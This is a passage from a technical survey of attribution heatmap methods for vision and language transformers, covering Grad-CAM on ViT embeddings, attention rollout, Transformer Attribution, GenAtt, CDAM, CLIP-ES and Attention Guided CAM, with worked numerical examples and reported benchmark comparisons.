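Experimental results also support clipping. In *Grad-SAM*, Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) scored words for BERT, a transformer that classifies text, by summing attention times gradient over all heads and layers. They masked all but the highest-scoring words and measured how well BERT still classified the text. On news articles with 20% of the words left, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.921 with clipping and 0.778 without. On film reviews with 30% left, it was 0.949 with clipping and 0.743 without. Attention with no gradient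 reached 0.855 on the news articles and 0.837 on the reviews, better than the unclipped method in both cases.

Barkan and colleagues explain that many attention entries are close to zero but have negative gradients, and together these can cancel the few large positive products. The advantage of clipping was much smaller when they removed the top 20% of words instead of keeping them. Accuracy on the news articles then fell by 0.140 with clipping and 0.120 without.

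The gain also varies between models. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) tested clipping on models that generate text about images. With gradients from the last layer, clipping raised the overlap between heatmap and object from 24.54 to 33.05 points for LLaVA, but by only 2 points for Florence-2 and 0.65 for PaliGemma. These scores measure localization rather than faithfulness.

Keeping the negative scores can help when an image contains several classes. In pictures with two kinds of animal, Cui and colleagues found that unclipped maps gave the target animal positive scores and the other animal negative scores, with less background noise. Unclipped maps were poor when only one class was present. Their evidence for this is example images rather than a benchmark.

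### What the example leaves out

The calculation ignores the queries and keys that set the attention weights, and it changes one weight at a time, which the softmax rules out. Agarwal and colleagues derive the gradient for the attention score before the softmax, which in the notation of the example is:

aⱼ(g · vⱼ − g · o)

Each patch's result depends on whether its value is better or worse for the class than the head's current average of 2.3. The results for the first head's three patches are −0.78, 0.51 and 0.27. Patch 1 has a positive score in every row of the first table, but its negative result here means that a closer match between its key and the class token's query would lower the class score.

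Removing patches shows the same thing. If patch 1 is removed and the softmax redistributes its weight, the weights of the other two patches become 0.75 and 0.25, and g · o rises from 2.3 to 4.25. Removing patch 2 instead lowers it to about 1.57, and removing patch 3 lowers it to 2.0. Patch 1's entrywise score of 0.6 is its contribution to the current output, which differs from the effect of removing it.

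*XAI for Transformers* (2022) writes the complete gradient for a token's embedding with two terms, one that passes through the token's content and one that passes through the attention weights. Some methods deliberately leave out the second term. *Playing the network backward* (2026) holds attention fixed and follows only the values, and it describes this choice as a modeling assumption about which question to answer.

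Including the query and key path does not always bring scores closer to the effect of removing a token. You et al. compared AttnLRP, which passes credit back through the softmax, with CP-LRP, a variant that passes it through the values alone. On BERT models for film reviews, CP-LRP matched the measured effect of removing each token more closely, and ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. One likely reason is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a linear function, which can be very inaccurate for a change as large as removing a token. However, AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests.

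The residual connection, the MLP and all later layers enter the example only through g. The residual connection carries the class token's earlier embedding past the head, so information the class token collected from patch 1 in previous blocks can affect the class score without appearing in any of the four maps. The MLP and later layers are nonlinear, so their response to the head's output may level off, and removing patch 2's contribution could then change the class score by much less than 1.2.

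## Grad-CAM on token embeddings

The value vectors in the worked example belong to one head and have two channels. Most people who run Grad-CAM on a ViT apply it instead to the full token embeddings, which have 768 channels that all 12 heads use.

### The default recipe

The pytorch-grad-cam default is F1 of the last block, the tokens just after the first layer normalization. For ViT-B/16 and the class "dog", the calculation has seven steps:

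1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the normalized tokens of block 12, a matrix of 197 rows and 768 columns.
2. Run one backward pass from the score for "dog" and keep the gradient of the same matrix.
3. Delete the class token's row from both.
4. Fold the other 196 rows into the 14 by 14 grid of patches, so that each channel becomes a small image.
5. Average the 196 gradients of each channel, which gives 768 weights.
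6. Multiply each channel's grid by its weight, add up the 768 grids and set negative results to zero.
7. Enlarge the result to 224 by 224 pixels.

Wall and colleagues write the fifth step the same way, leaving the class token out of the average. Other software, including the *GradCAM example* in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, has copied the choice of layer.

Let xⱼ be the normalized embedding of patch *j* and Gⱼ its gradient. The fifth and sixth steps then reduce to one line:

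scoreⱼ = ReLU(w · xⱼ), where w = (1/196) Σᵢ Gᵢ

Grad-CAM compares every patch with the same vector w. If the layer normalization's gains were all one and its biases all zero, every xⱼ would have the same length, √768 ≈ 27.7, and the heatmap would rank patches only by the angle between xⱼ and w. Learned gains and biases let the lengths vary, but direction still matters more than it would without the normalization.

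The contents of w follow from the algebra of a single head. Let W_V and W_K be the matrices that turn an embedding into a value and a key, and let q be the class token's query. With a, g, v and o as in the worked example, the gradient for patch *j* is:

Gⱼ = aⱼ [W_Vᵀg + (g · vⱼ − g · o) W_Kᵀq / √d]

The first term describes a change in the content that patch *j* passes on, and the second a change in how well its key matches the class token's query. Both terms contain the attention weight aⱼ, so the patches that the class token attends to most dominate the average w. In a full layer, the contributions of the 12 heads add up.

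The sixth step applies w to all patches, including those that get almost no attention from the class token, so the heatmap partly shows how closely each patch resembles the influential ones. A patch of sky that gets almost no attention can still appear bright if its embedding points the same way as w, even though changing that embedding would barely affect the score.

### Zero gradient at the last block's output

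Applying Grad-CAM to the last layer of a standard ViT gives a blank heatmap, because the patch tokens that leave block 12 have zero gradient. People who come from convolutional networks tend to pick this layer.

Cheng (2025) traces the problem to the lack of global pooling, which a convolutional network applies to its final feature map. Because the classifier uses only the class token, the other tokens in the last layer remain untrained.

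Untrained tokens can still contain information about the image. *Adversarial Normalization* (Choi, 2023) argues that each patch token's output vector retains the image information of its location. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) tested a similar claim on a ViT-B/16 with a class token by applying the classification head to each final patch token. The head ranked the correct class first for 72.7% of the patches that overlapped the object's bounding box. The same weights process the class token and the patches, and the residual connections carry forward what the patches contained before. The heatmap is blank because the final patch tokens have no path to the class score, and it doesn't measure how much information they contain.

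### Transformers that average their patch tokens

Some transformers have no class token. They average the final patch tokens and pass the average to the classifier, as many convolutional networks do with their feature maps. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, ends with a 7 by 7 grid of tokens, each with 1,024 channels.

The zero-gradient problem vanishes in these models. Let hⱼ be the final token of patch *j*, N the number of patches, and u and b the classifier's weights and bias for one class. The class score is:

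y = u · (1/N) Σⱼ hⱼ + b = (1/N) Σⱼ (u · hⱼ + b)

Karjauv uses this identity to interpret the image's score as the average of its patches' scores. If four patches score 6, 2, 1 and −1, the image scores 2. The gradient with respect to every hⱼ is u/N, so pooled and entrywise weighting produce the same map. With a bias of zero, the four patches receive values before the ReLU of 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 2. Class activation mapping therefore splits the score exactly in these transformers, as it does in convolutional networks.

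The exact split requires a linear classifier, but the equal gradients do not, because any classifier that receives only the average has the same derivative with respect to every patch token. With a nonlinear classifier, the patch shares no longer add up to the score, and reading patches one at a time can become much less informative. When Karjauv replaced the linear head of a small convolutional network with a three-layer one, the share of object cells with the correct top class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%, while accuracy on whole images rose slightly. In a small transformer, the share fell only from 49.7% to 47.4%. Karjauv suggests that self-attention had already given each patch token the context that a convolutional cell lacks.

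Averaging also explains how a class can score high in one place and low overall. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, Swin classified 18.0% of the images correctly, but in 51.1% of the images the correct class ranked first in at least one of the 49 cells. Part of that gap arises because the per-cell test is easier, with 49 chances to be right.

### CLIP-ES and the softmax as gradient target

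An early and influential use of the embedding recipe was to produce training data for segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIP-ES for cases where the annotations list the objects in an image but not their locations. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to judge whether an image and a text match. CLIP-ES gets its first heatmaps from CLIP without further training, whereas earlier systems trained a classifier on the target dataset.

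For each class name, CLIP turns a short text into a vector. The class score Y is the cosine similarity between this vector and the image's vector, divided by a temperature constant. According to *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which builds on CLIP-ES, the feature map comes from just before the last self-attention layer, which fits F1 of the last block. Each channel's weight is the average of its gradients. CLIP-ES thus uses the same tensor and weighting as the default recipe but a different gradient target.

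Standard Grad-CAM differentiates Y. Lin and colleagues found that the resulting maps confused objects with their usual surroundings, such as a boat with the water. They differentiated the probability after a softmax instead, computed over the classes in the image and a list of common backgrounds. If sᶜ is the probability of class *c* and Mᶜ is its ordinary Grad-CAM map before the ReLU, their formula for the weights implies a simple relation between the old and new maps:

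new map for class *c* = ReLU(sᶜ (Mᶜ − Σₖ sᵏMᵏ))

The new map keeps a patch only if its evidence for class *c* exceeds the probability-weighted average over all candidates. Suppose "boat" has probability 0.6 and "water" 0.4.

| Patch | Ordinary map for "boat" | Ordinary map for "water" | New value for "boat" before ReLU | New map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hull | 2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| On the water | 1 | 3 | −0.48 | 0 |

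The ordinary map highlights the water patch at half the strength of the hull, and the new map removes it. With only two candidates, the values for "water" before the ReLU are the negatives of those for "boat", so no patch can be highlighted for both. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided the probability when generating images because it can rise when another class's score falls, but that competition between classes is useful for segmentation.

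It also makes the heatmap depend on the list of candidates, so adding "water" changes the map for "boat" even though the image and the network stay the same. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Lin and colleagues compared 20 prompt templates on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation dataset, and found that templates that spread the probability more evenly over the objects in an image tended to give better masks. They settled on "a clean origami" followed by the class name. For people, whose heatmaps tended to cover only the face, "person with clothes" worked better than "person".

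CLIP normally takes its image vector from the class token. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare this with averaging the patch tokens and find that averaging works better. This is probably because the gradient then reaches the patches of the last block through the rows of all 196 patches in each attention matrix, instead of through the class token's row alone. The few patches that the class token attends to most therefore have less influence on the channel weights.

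Lin and colleagues refined the maps with attention weights and then trained a segmentation network on the resulting masks. They reported the best results at the time on PASCAL VOC 2012 and MS COCO 2014, and produced the masks in about a tenth of the time earlier methods needed. These results support the recipe as a way of finding objects, but they do not test whether the heatmaps are faithful to CLIP's own decisions, and the prompts and the refinement step also contributed to the masks.

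### Rotating the channels

Rotating the embedding channels leaves the pooled score unchanged, so the heatmap is not affected by Wall and colleagues' objection that single channels may have no meaning of their own.

This holds exactly at F1, even though layer normalization treats channels separately, because F1 comes after the normalization and only the linear maps for queries, keys and values take it as input. If every normalized token is multiplied by a rotation matrix R and those three maps undo the rotation, every output of the network stays the same, and (Rw) · (Rxⱼ) = w · xⱼ.

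In a toy example with two channels, R maps (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6). The last two rows of the table compare the pooled score with a rule that sets negative products to zero in each channel before summing.

| | Original channels | Rotated channels |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Patch 1 | (1, 5) | (4.6, 2.2) |
| Patch 2 | (2, 0) | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Pooled scores of patches 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
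| Scores with clipping in each channel | 1 and 2 | 2.76 and 2 |

Both versions of the network compute the same function, but under the clipping rule, the change of coordinates switches the patch rated more important from patch 2 to patch 1.

Rotating the embedding channels can change the map from any method that singles out individual channels, including LayerCAM, AblationCAM, Score-CAM and ViT-CX, which masks the image with groups of similar channels. HiResCAM's map stays the same because it sums the products of value and gradient without clipping them first, which gives a dot product. EigenCAM's map also stays the same, since the direction in which the tokens vary most rotates with the tokens.

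The channels of a trained ViT may still be meaningful, because training could favor some coordinates. A channel-by-channel method might then work well in practice, but it needs evidence about the particular model, while the pooled score does not. For the same reason, listing the channels with the largest Grad-CAM weights as the "concepts" behind a prediction is unjustified unless someone has separately shown what they represent.

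### Whether deep tokens stay local

Folding the tokens back into a grid places the score of token *i* over patch *i*. By block 12, attention has mixed token *i* with all the other tokens 11 times, and no rotation argument can guarantee that it still represents its own patch.

Karjauv measured the mixing by masking out the object in each ImageNet photograph. The classifier labeled every cell of the final grid, first on the intact image and then on the masked one. The table gives the share of images in which at least one cell outside the object's bounding box received the object's class.

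| Model | Object visible | Object masked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT (convolution and attention) | 90.3% | 37.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with class token | 86.2% | 24.4% |

In the models with attention, much of the evidence in the background disappears when the object is masked, so some background tokens must have been carrying information about the object. A heatmap that highlights such a token shows where the network stores evidence, but the pixels that supplied the evidence may be elsewhere. Karjauv warns that masks make images unnatural. In one test on ResNet-50, adding a mask to a picture of an empty spider web caused part of the web to be classified as "garden spider". The measure is also lenient, since it requires only one background cell.

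In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) asked whether the tokens at an object's location are the ones that most resemble its class. They applied each model's final normalization and classification head to every patch token, mostly at the output of the second-to-last block. The default recipe reads the same tokens after a different normalization. For CLIP and similar models, they compared each token with the text "a photo of a [class name]".

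They then averaged the token scores separately for the object and the background, using object outlines from the PartImageNet++ dataset. Their main measure is the share of images in which the object's average is higher. They call a model aligned if this share is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable if it is in between. Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted.

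| Classifier | Images with higher scores on the object | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

Neither architecture nor accuracy predicts the outcome. DeiT-B and DeiT-S are two sizes of the same design, and both classify well. The two versions of ViT-B/16 in the table differ in training. All the models that match images with text were inverted, with shares between 1.5% and 22.5%. Within an architecture, more training data and longer training tended to strengthen the inversion. Embedding length does not explain the inverted classifiers, because comparing only directions gave nearly the same shares.

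Schaffer and colleagues also trained small ViTs on artificial images, each with an 8 by 8 pixel object placed at random in a field of noise. The contrast in variance between object and noise had the largest effect on the outcome but did not fully determine it. In some configurations, three training runs that differed only in their random seed each fell into a different one of the three categories. For a one-layer toy transformer, the researchers proved that some weights produce an aligned map and others an inverted one while giving identical, optimal predictions, so the training loss cannot favor either.

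The inversion damages Grad-CAM less than it first appears to. An inverted model still separates object from background in almost every image, but with the opposite sign, so its tokens keep much information about position. Decoding a token with the classifier's weights skips the last block, whereas Grad-CAM's gradient passes through it. Suppose the classifier uses only the first channel, the object's token is (−1, 0), and a background token is (0, 0). Suppose also that the class token attends to each with a weight of 0.5 and the value map multiplies embeddings by −2. Decoding gives the object −1 and the background 0, which is inverted, but the class token receives 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = 1 from the object. With attention held fixed, the gradient at each patch is (−1, 0), so Grad-CAM gives the object 1 and the background 0.

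CLIP-ES fits this account because it finds objects with Grad-CAM in CLIP models, even though their decoded patch tokens are strongly inverted. The comparison is loose, because CLIP-ES also changes the gradient target and averages the patch tokens. Schaffer and colleagues tested only decoding without gradients, so it is unknown how often Grad-CAM maps invert across these models.

*Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) explains more specifically how CLIP loses locality. Some "global" patches draw so much attention that the attention weights of ordinary patches depend mainly on how well those patches match the global ones. This helps the class token summarize the image but weakens the correspondence between patches that show the same thing. Grad-CAM cannot undo this mixing, because its pooled weights can correct a sign reversal shared by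 all tokens but cannot return information to the patch it came from.

### Class-Discriminative Attention Maps

*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) introduces CDAM, an embedding-channel method with entrywise weighting, although its name suggests that it scores attention entries. CDAM takes gradients at the normalized tokens that enter the last attention layer (F1 of the last block), the same tensor that the default Grad-CAM recipe uses. Its score for patch *j* is the sum over channels of each value times its own gradient, xⱼ · Gⱼ. Apart from the final ReLU, this is the same calculation that HiResCAM makes on that tensor.

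The word "attention" in CDAM's name refers to a pattern seen on 1,000 ImageNet images, where patches with almost no attention from the class token also had CDAM scores close to zero. Brocki and Chung concluded that CDAM scales attention by each token's relevance, but said they had no theoretical argument for the pattern. They expected the terms involving the derivative of the attention weights to break the pattern, and inferred that these terms must vanish or cancel.

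The formula for Gⱼ supplies the argument. The softmax derivative contains the factor aⱼ too, so every term goes to zero with the attention weight and nothing has to cancel. For one head, leaving out bias terms and writing rⱼ for the attention score before the softmax, CDAM gives:

xⱼ · Gⱼ = aⱼ (g · vⱼ) + aⱼ rⱼ (g · vⱼ − g · o)

The first term is attention times its own gradient, which is the entrywise score of an attention-map method. Brocki and Chung's simplified formula keeps only this term, which would make the two kinds of method identical in the last block, but the second term generally doesn't vanish. In the worked example, attention scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 before the softmax produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attention-map scores are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.5, while the CDAM scores are −0.80, 1.76 and 0.50. Patch 1's score changes sign because its second term is −1.40.

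Brocki and Chung mention in a footnote that normalized tokens gave far better results than the tokens before normalization. In the last block, a patch can affect the class score only through its normalized embedding, and normalization removes a token's overall scale. Doubling the unnormalized embedding therefore leaves the class score unchanged, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the embedding. Summing value times gradient over the channels of the unnormalized tokens gives no usable heatmap, because the sum is zero for every patch, apart from a tiny remainder caused by the small constant that software adds to avoid division by zero.

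Unlike Grad-CAM, CDAM keeps negative scores, which mark evidence against the class. CDAM can also take the gradient of the similarity between the image's class token and the average class token of about 30 example images, so a user can map a concept that no classifier has learned. In a photograph of an elephant, part of the trunk counted against "African elephant" and in favor of "zebra", probably because its wrinkles resemble stripes.

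Brocki and Chung compared each method's scores with the effect of removing one patch token at a time before the first block. The correlation was 0.44 for CDAM, 0.34 for a method that accumulates attention times gradient across layers, and 0.10 for raw attention. CDAM's correlation with raw attention was 0.12, which is low for a method that supposedly rescales attention, though CDAM's negative scores partly explain this.

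A deletion test also compared removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first, where a larger difference is better. The results depended heavily on the images.

| Method | Selected images (X_multi) | Selected images, target class compared with a wrong class | Random ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 632 | 739 | 623 |
| CDAM, smoothed | 827 | 823 | 890 |
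| Attention times gradient, accumulated across layers | 643 | 293 | 957 |
| Raw attention | 393 | 0 | 771 |

CDAM's clearest advantage is in telling classes apart. Raw attention scores zero on this because it uses no class information and so gives the same map for every class. On random ImageNet images, however, plain CDAM did worse than raw attention.

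## Heatmaps from self-attention in image classifiers

Raw attention is the simplest heatmap made from an attention matrix. It takes the class token's row in the last block, averages it over the heads and overlays the 196 patch entries on the image. Because the 11 earlier blocks have mixed information between tokens, a large entry for patch 87 may reflect content from elsewhere in the image. More complex methods trace attention back through the earlier blocks, multiply the entries by gradients, or do both.

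### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to trace attention in deep layers back to the input. They trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads each, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Its attention weights were nearly uniform in the upper layers, probably because the embeddings there had mixed so much that they carried similar information.

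Rollout has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix W per layer.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left, and read the class token's row.

The second step accounts for the residual connection. If attention averaged the embeddings V with weights W, the layer would output V + WV = (I + W)V, and halving I + W makes each row sum to one again. This simplification leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalization and the MLP.

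Suppose a two-layer network processes a class token and two patches. In the second layer, one head's class row is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the other's is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), so their average is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The table lists the entries in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2.

| Row | Average attention | After adding the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
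| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The class token's row of the product is:

0.6 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) = (0.38, 0.23, 0.39)

Raw attention in the last layer gives patch 1 three times the weight of patch 2, but rollout gives patch 2 the higher score, 0.39 to 0.23. Each rollout score is a sum over paths through the network, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also writes it this way. Patch 2 gets 0.18 from the path that enters the class token in layer 1 and stays there, 0.12 from the path through patch 1, and 0.09 from the path that stays at patch 2 until layer 2. Without the identity matrix, the scores would be 0.12 for the class token, 0.12 for patch 1 and 0.76 for patch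 2, and patch 1 would lose most of the credit for its own content.

Rollout's fixed weight of one half for each residual connection matters more in deeper networks. After 12 layers, the path that uses only residual connections has a weight of 0.5¹², or 1/4096, however little the attention layers change the token. Abnar and Zuidema noticed that the residual connections fade from their rollout maps in higher layers, and this repeated halving explains much of the fading.

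Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model trained on one grammatical task. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these effects and the last layer's scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, with 0.69 against 0.32. The improvement from rollout was much smaller on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that they tested on film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

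The same paper introduced attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from the class token to each input token. Its scores correlated slightly better with input gradients than rollout's did, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, and 197⁴ is about 1.5 billion. Rollout needs only matrix multiplications, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for attention maps when they introduced the ViT.

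### Why every class gets the same map

None of rollout's three steps uses a class score. The network computes all its attention matrices before the classification head runs, so swapping the head's weights for "dog" and "cat" would swap the two scores but leave the rollout map unchanged. The rollout function in the software library PyHealth accepts a class index for compatibility with other methods, but ignores it.

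For a photograph with a dog and a cat, rollout can at best show which patches supplied the class token's content, not which of them favored "dog". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* points out that rollout also doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so two paths whose effects cancel can both make a patch brighter.

### Relevance and gradients across layers

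That paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced a method, later known as Transformer Attribution, that keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but changes what goes into each matrix. For each block, it computes:

M = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention matrix, R holds a relevance score for each attention entry, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. The method multiplies the matrices M from all blocks and uses the class token's row as the heatmap.

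The relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP gives the chosen class a relevance of one and passes this amount backward through the network. At each layer, it divides each output's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed, and the total should stay the same.

Two operations in a transformer cause problems for basic relevance propagation. When a layer multiplies two computed matrices, such as attention and values, the basic rule gives the full relevance to both and doubles the total. When a residual connection adds two branches, the rule preserves the total but can produce huge scores. If the branches contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for one branch and −99 for the other. Transformer Attribution rescales each branch's relevance by the absolute size of its total, which gives the branches 100/199 and 99/199,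 about half each.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP. Their second method, which Mehri calls GenAtt, begins with R = I and updates it at every layer:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, and then R ← R + ĀR

In this formula, R is the running result, not an LRP score. Because R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, the updates produce the same kind of product as rollout. The three methods differ only in the matrix they add to the identity.

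| Method | Matrix added to the identity in each layer |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Mean of A over heads |
| Transformer Attribution | Mean of the positive part of ∇A ⊙ R |
| GenAtt | Mean of the positive part of ∇A ⊙ A |

The table leaves out rollout's factor of one half in each layer, which divides the whole product by 4,096 in a 12-layer network and doesn't change the heatmap.

The gradient makes the map depend on the class. In the two-layer example, with one head per layer, suppose the layer 2 gradients for "dog" in the class token's row are (0, 1, −1), so that Ā has the row (0, 0.6, 0) after clipping. Suppose also that layer 1 has positive products only in patch 1's row, which becomes (0, 0.2, 0.4). The final scores for "dog" are then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 for patch 1 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for patch 2. For "cat", suppose the attention weights are the same, but the layer 2 gradients are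 (0, −1, 2) and layer 1 has no positive products. Patch 1 then scores 0 and patch 2 scores 0.4.

The gradient also weights the heads unequally and, as in the one-head example, depends on the value vectors. GenAtt's scores therefore depend on the content that tokens pass on, even though the method reads only attention matrices in the forward pass.

Multiplying these products across layers counts some attention twice. In the "dog" example, the gradient for patch 1's attention to patch 2 in layer 1 already includes the class token's attention to patch 1 in layer 2, because patch 1 affects the class score through that attention. GenAtt then multiplies by it again. If the class token's attention to patch 1 fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the influence of the path through both layers would fall by about half, but the path's GenAtt score would fall to a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.06. The scores are useful for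 ranking patches, but they therefore don't split the class score into shares.

### Results on ImageNet

Both papers tested a ViT-Base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The 2020 paper also compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 images, and the last column of the table shows the mean overlap. All maps in the table explain the predicted class.

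| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42% |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37% |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82% |
| LRP, last attention matrix only | 50.49 | 19.64 | 57.94% |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95% |
| GenAtt | 54.61 | 17.32 | – |

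GenAtt and Transformer Attribution perform almost equally well, which Chefer and colleagues took as evidence that LRP is unnecessary. Dropping LRP made the method much easier to use, because LRP requires custom code for every layer of the network, whereas GenAtt only records attention matrices and their gradients.

In the 2020 paper, replacing the gradient ∇A with A in the Transformer Attribution formula lowered the overlap modestly, from 61.95% to 59.88%. Using only the block closest to the output gave 59.93%, so tracing relevance through earlier blocks added about two points. Using only the block closest to the input gave 39.06%.

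Chefer and colleagues ran the second paper's segmentation test on DETR, an object detector with a separate encoder and decoder. GenAtt reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. A mask counted as correct if it overlapped the object by at least 20%, because the baselines scored little better than chance at a stricter threshold.

GenAtt's advantage doesn't hold for every transformer. Mehri later found that GenAtt did worse than simpler baselines, including Grad-CAM, on EVA Large, a bigger vision transformer.

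### Grad-CAM with heads as channels

The Grad-CAM baseline in the 2020 paper had the worst result in all three columns. The main text describes it in one sentence as treating the class token of the last attention layer as the feature map. A reader could take the class token to mean its 768 embedding channels, but those have no patch axis, so they can't form a heatmap.

The appendix gives the dimensions. It starts from the last layer's attention tensor, which has 12 heads and 197 by 197 entries in each. It keeps the class token's row, drops the class token's own column, and folds the rest into 12 grids of 14 by 14. The heads serve as the channels, and the 2021 paper confirms this by describing the baseline as Grad-CAM on the heads of the attention map. With aₕⱼ for the attention that head *h* gives patch *j*, the standard formula becomes:

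heatmapⱼ = ReLU(Σₕ wₕaₕⱼ), where wₕ = (1/196) Σⱼ ∂y/∂aₕⱼ

Chefer, Gur and Wolf chose this tensor to avoid the zero gradients at the network's output. F1 of the last block also avoids them and holds embedding channels, but the comparison doesn't include it.

Four entries in the published results are all scores for the class token's row of the last attention matrix, which helps explain the poor result.

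| Score for each entry of the same row | Overlap with object |
|---|---|
| Attention with pooled gradients (Grad-CAM) | 40.82% |
| Attention alone | 46.37% |
| LRP relevance | 57.94% |
| LRP relevance times gradient, clipped | 59.93% |

The results span 19 points, although the tensor, the model and the images are the same. Using pooled gradients even produced a worse map than using no gradients. The baseline's score is therefore weak evidence against using attention entries for heatmaps, and it doesn't bear on Grad-CAM applied to embeddings.

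Averaging the gradient over 196 patches can give a useful head's weight the wrong sign. Suppose a head puts half its attention on a single dog patch, where the gradient is 2, and spreads the other half over 195 background patches, where the gradient is −0.1. The average gradient is (2 − 19.5)/196, or about −0.09. Grad-CAM then gives the head a negative weight, and the dog patch gets the most negative score because it has the most attention. Entrywise weighting, which multiplies each patch's attention by its own gradient, gives the dog patch 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the background a total of −0.05.

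Such reversals may explain why, in the 2020 paper's tests of BERT on film reviews, Grad-CAM often highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict. On photographs with two objects, however, Grad-CAM was the only baseline whose map changed with the class. Rollout had a different problem with text, where it focused mostly on the token that separates passages.

### Attention Guided CAM

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, also use the class token's rows, but they take them from every block and weight each entry separately. They prefer attention matrices as feature maps because the matrices record how strongly pairs of patches correlate and preserve each patch's position. The class token's row in each attention matrix has one entry per patch, whereas the class token that enters the classifier has no patch axis.

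The entries can therefore go back into the image grid, but entry *j* may also reflect patches other than patch *j*, because earlier blocks have already mixed the tokens. The embedding matrix keeps the same patch order and undergoes the same mixing, so position alone is no reason to prefer attention entries to embedding channels at a given depth.

Leem and Seo's other concern is the softmax, which exaggerates the largest scores and can produce bright spots on plain backgrounds. They replace it with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between zero and one without reference to the other scores:

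heatmap = Σ over blocks and heads of sigmoid(S) ⊙ ReLU(α)

S is the class token's row of attention scores before the softmax, and α is the gradient with respect to the corresponding attention weights. The prediction still uses the softmax. In earlier blocks, α includes only the gradient that flows back through the class token's residual connections and MLPs, and excludes its routes through later attention layers.

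| Attention score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The patches keep the same order within a head, but the patch with a score of 4 gets 98% as much weight as the strongest patch instead of 14%. This helps a heatmap cover a whole object, which earns a higher score on localization tests. However, the patch with a score of 0 also gets half the maximum weight, although it contributed almost nothing to the head's output. Separating relevant patches from irrelevant ones then depends mostly on the gradient α.

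Attention Guided CAM also combines gradients with respect to the softmax weights with sigmoid values, which is a mathematical mismatch. Leem and Seo justify this by assuming that attention scores vary smoothly, so that the derivative of the softmax with respect to the sigmoid is close to 1. In the table's example, the derivative of the softmax weight with respect to its own score is about 43 times the sigmoid's for the highest score and 0.009 times the sigmoid's for the lowest. The approximation is therefore poor in the peaked heads that the sigmoid is meant to correct.

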